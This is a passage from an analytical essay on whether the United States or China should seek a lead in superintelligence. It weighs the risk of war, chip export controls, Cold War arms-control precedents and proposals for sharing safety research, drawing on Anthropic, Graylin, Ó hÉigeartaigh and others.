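War may still be unlikely, and Rendall and colleagues give three reasons: leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a smaller shift in power. Visible signs that one side's AI was rapidly improving itself would be especially dangerous. Even an unfounded fear that AI could find submarines or disable missiles might make a government quicker to fire in a crisis. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with powerful AI, which he gives as a reason for democracies to lead. A Chinese general who shared that doubt could see it as a reason to stop them.

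Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, questions whether China is in this race at all. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not reject P1 outright, since he finds it plausible that a leader could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely. But he argues that Americans have assumed China is competing for that lead. He thinks some sincerely believe in the race and others may be exaggerating it for gain.

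If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, China is focused on fitting AI into factories and has, for now, accepted second place at the frontier. The United States would already have room to be careful, and the greatest risk to P4 would be an American campaign loud enough to convince Beijing that it had to compete. His conclusion is too strong as a description of Chinese industry, since companies like Alibaba openly pursue superintelligence, but it may still hold for the Chinese state. The triple-risk paper adds that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be surprising if it believed it was in a race for survival.

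*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), by Alvin Graylin, is the most direct attack on P1. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, argues that no threshold brings lasting dominance. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and leads in software disappear faster. He argues that how widely a country uses AI matters more, and that several countries can do well at this at once.

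Graylin argues that the rivalry is a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In his version, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares. He wants both countries to concentrate on practical uses first and pursue superintelligence jointly once they know how to manage it.

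The comparison works only if neither country can catch the stag alone, and supporters of P1 think that one of them can. Graylin's argument that repeated dealings favour starting with cooperation has the same weakness, because a player who expects one round to end the game has less reason to care about its reputation. He is more convincing about trade, where the rounds do repeat, and he concedes that military competition is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Triolo's warning doesn't depend on who is right, because two governments that wrongly believe in a decisive advantage may still fight over it.

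### Propaganda, chips and bargaining from strength

Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that Chinese complaints about it are propaganda. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies, not coexistence. In his written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he treats Chinese boasts about chips as propaganda and gives more weight to Xi's admission to the Politburo that China lags.

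That is a sensible way to read Chinese sources, and it largely answers the challenge about knowledge, since statements that officials would make anyway are poor evidence against P3. But it does not help defend P4. If Chhabra is right, China's leaders want dominance whatever they say about hegemony, and they will resist second place even harder. The Politburo would refuse second place whether it is cynical or frightened, but if it is frightened, reassurance might change its mind. An American who is unsure which it is gives up that chance by assuming the worst.

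Another reply is that China's wishes don't matter if it lacks the chips to act on them. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another estimate it cites is that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. On this account, Chinese models have stayed close because their developers smuggle chips, rent computers abroad and copy the abilities of American models. A government that closed those routes could gain the 12-to-24-month lead it wants.

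Graylin draws the opposite lesson from the same years. By his estimate, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls, and the controls hastened China's development of its own chips. The shrinking gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, since China might have caught up altogether without them. Graylin accepts that the controls serve legitimate security purposes and could gain time in a conflict. But Anthropic's forecast depends on much better enforcement than there has been so far.

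Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that supports AI regulation. He accepts that Chinese companies depend on copying, and infers that they advance at roughly the pace of American companies and would probably slow down if the Americans did. Anthropic wants to stop the copying so that the United States can pull ahead. If Hyams is right, the United States already has some of the time Anthropic hopes to gain, because Chinese companies depend on its progress. He may be too confident, since Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries, but his argument weakens the claim that any American pause would give China the lead.

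Even a secure lead is safe only if the leading country gives up part of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead for extra work on alignment. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and American companies are releasing models with dramatic new abilities. The lead gives democracies time to write rules, but nobody in the scenario slows down. A lead can't grow while the leader is giving it up, and giving up most of it would bring back the narrow race that Anthropic fears. Amodei's September proposal to pace the frontier takes this choice more seriously, but the Trump administration has not done so.

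The remaining reply is that a large lead would make China more willing to negotiate. It would at least give Washington something to trade, and a weaker country may accept limits on both sides if the alternative is to fall further behind. But the United States failed in the clearest test of bargaining from a monopoly. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control atomic energy. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, rejected the plan and tested its own weapon in 1949. It objected, much as the *Global Times* did to Amodei, that the Americans wanted to lock in their advantage before discussing restraint.

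Later cases are mixed. The superpowers signed their first agreements to limit strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, which suggests that equality helps. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed the arrival of new American missiles in Europe, which suggests that pressure can help too. In both cases each side could count the other's missiles reasonably well. AI is harder to count, as Rendall and his co-authors observe, and measurements of what it can do are often wrong. Aschenbrenner's bargain requires China to know that it has lost, and if China has only the word of a rival whose best models are secret, it has good reason to keep trying.

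Making second place less frightening would help P4 most. Triolo suggests government talks on advanced AI, relaxed controls on chips for running models and a place for Chinese companies in industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. The triple-risk paper adds that a country can publish its safety research without waiting for an agreement, because it gains nothing if a rival loses control of superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that supporters of racing neglect the alternatives. Relaxing chip controls would reduce the United States' lead, and Anthropic would object, but sharing safety research would usually reduce the lead much less.

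### The Chinese claim under the same test

A Chinese supporter of version 4, the view that China must get ahead first for safety's sake, faces both challenges and is worse placed to answer them. His confidence is no better evidence than an American's. China's shorter list of recent wars can be checked and counts in his favour. But when he says that the Chinese state keeps AI under control, he is asking foreigners to trust a government that can punish anyone who reports otherwise. Openness about accidents would help his case more than another white paper, and China could be open about them without becoming a democracy.

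His P4 is also weaker, because China is behind. The United States can at least imagine using its existing lead to be more cautious. China would first have to overtake it, which would leave less room for caution. Americans would not accept second place either. They have already restricted China's access to chips, and Amodei describes keeping the Communist Party from taking the lead as an "existential imperative". A Chinese drive for dominance would bring more such measures, however benevolent its purpose. China's promise never to seek hegemony would not prevent this, for the same reason that an American promise of noninterference would not satisfy Beijing.

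Version 3, the claim that Chinese leadership makes AI safer or the world more stable, rests on no better knowledge, though someone can hold it without recommending a race. Version 1 holds in a limited form. The record of American wars and chip controls supports the complaint that American dominance is dangerous to some countries, but that doesn't show that anyone else's dominance would be less dangerous.

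Version 2 avoids most of this difficulty. Someone who thinks nobody should dominate AI need not believe his own country is the safe one, and he can ask a rival to accept equality, which is easier than accepting defeat. But he must explain how equality would last. If AI can speed up its own improvement, a small gap might become a large one before either side could respond, and each government would have reason to prepare for that. Each country would need a way to see what the other was building, which China has been no more eager to provide than the United States has been.

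A balance of power between governments would also do little to protect the people they govern. Amodei warns of a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers with equally strong AI cannot conquer one another but can each repress their own populations indefinitely. Chinese advocates of version 2 treat each country's social system as its own affair, so they have no reply to this. An American who accepted equality with China for the sake of peace would have to accept that repression, which would fall mostly on people in China who had no part in the decision.
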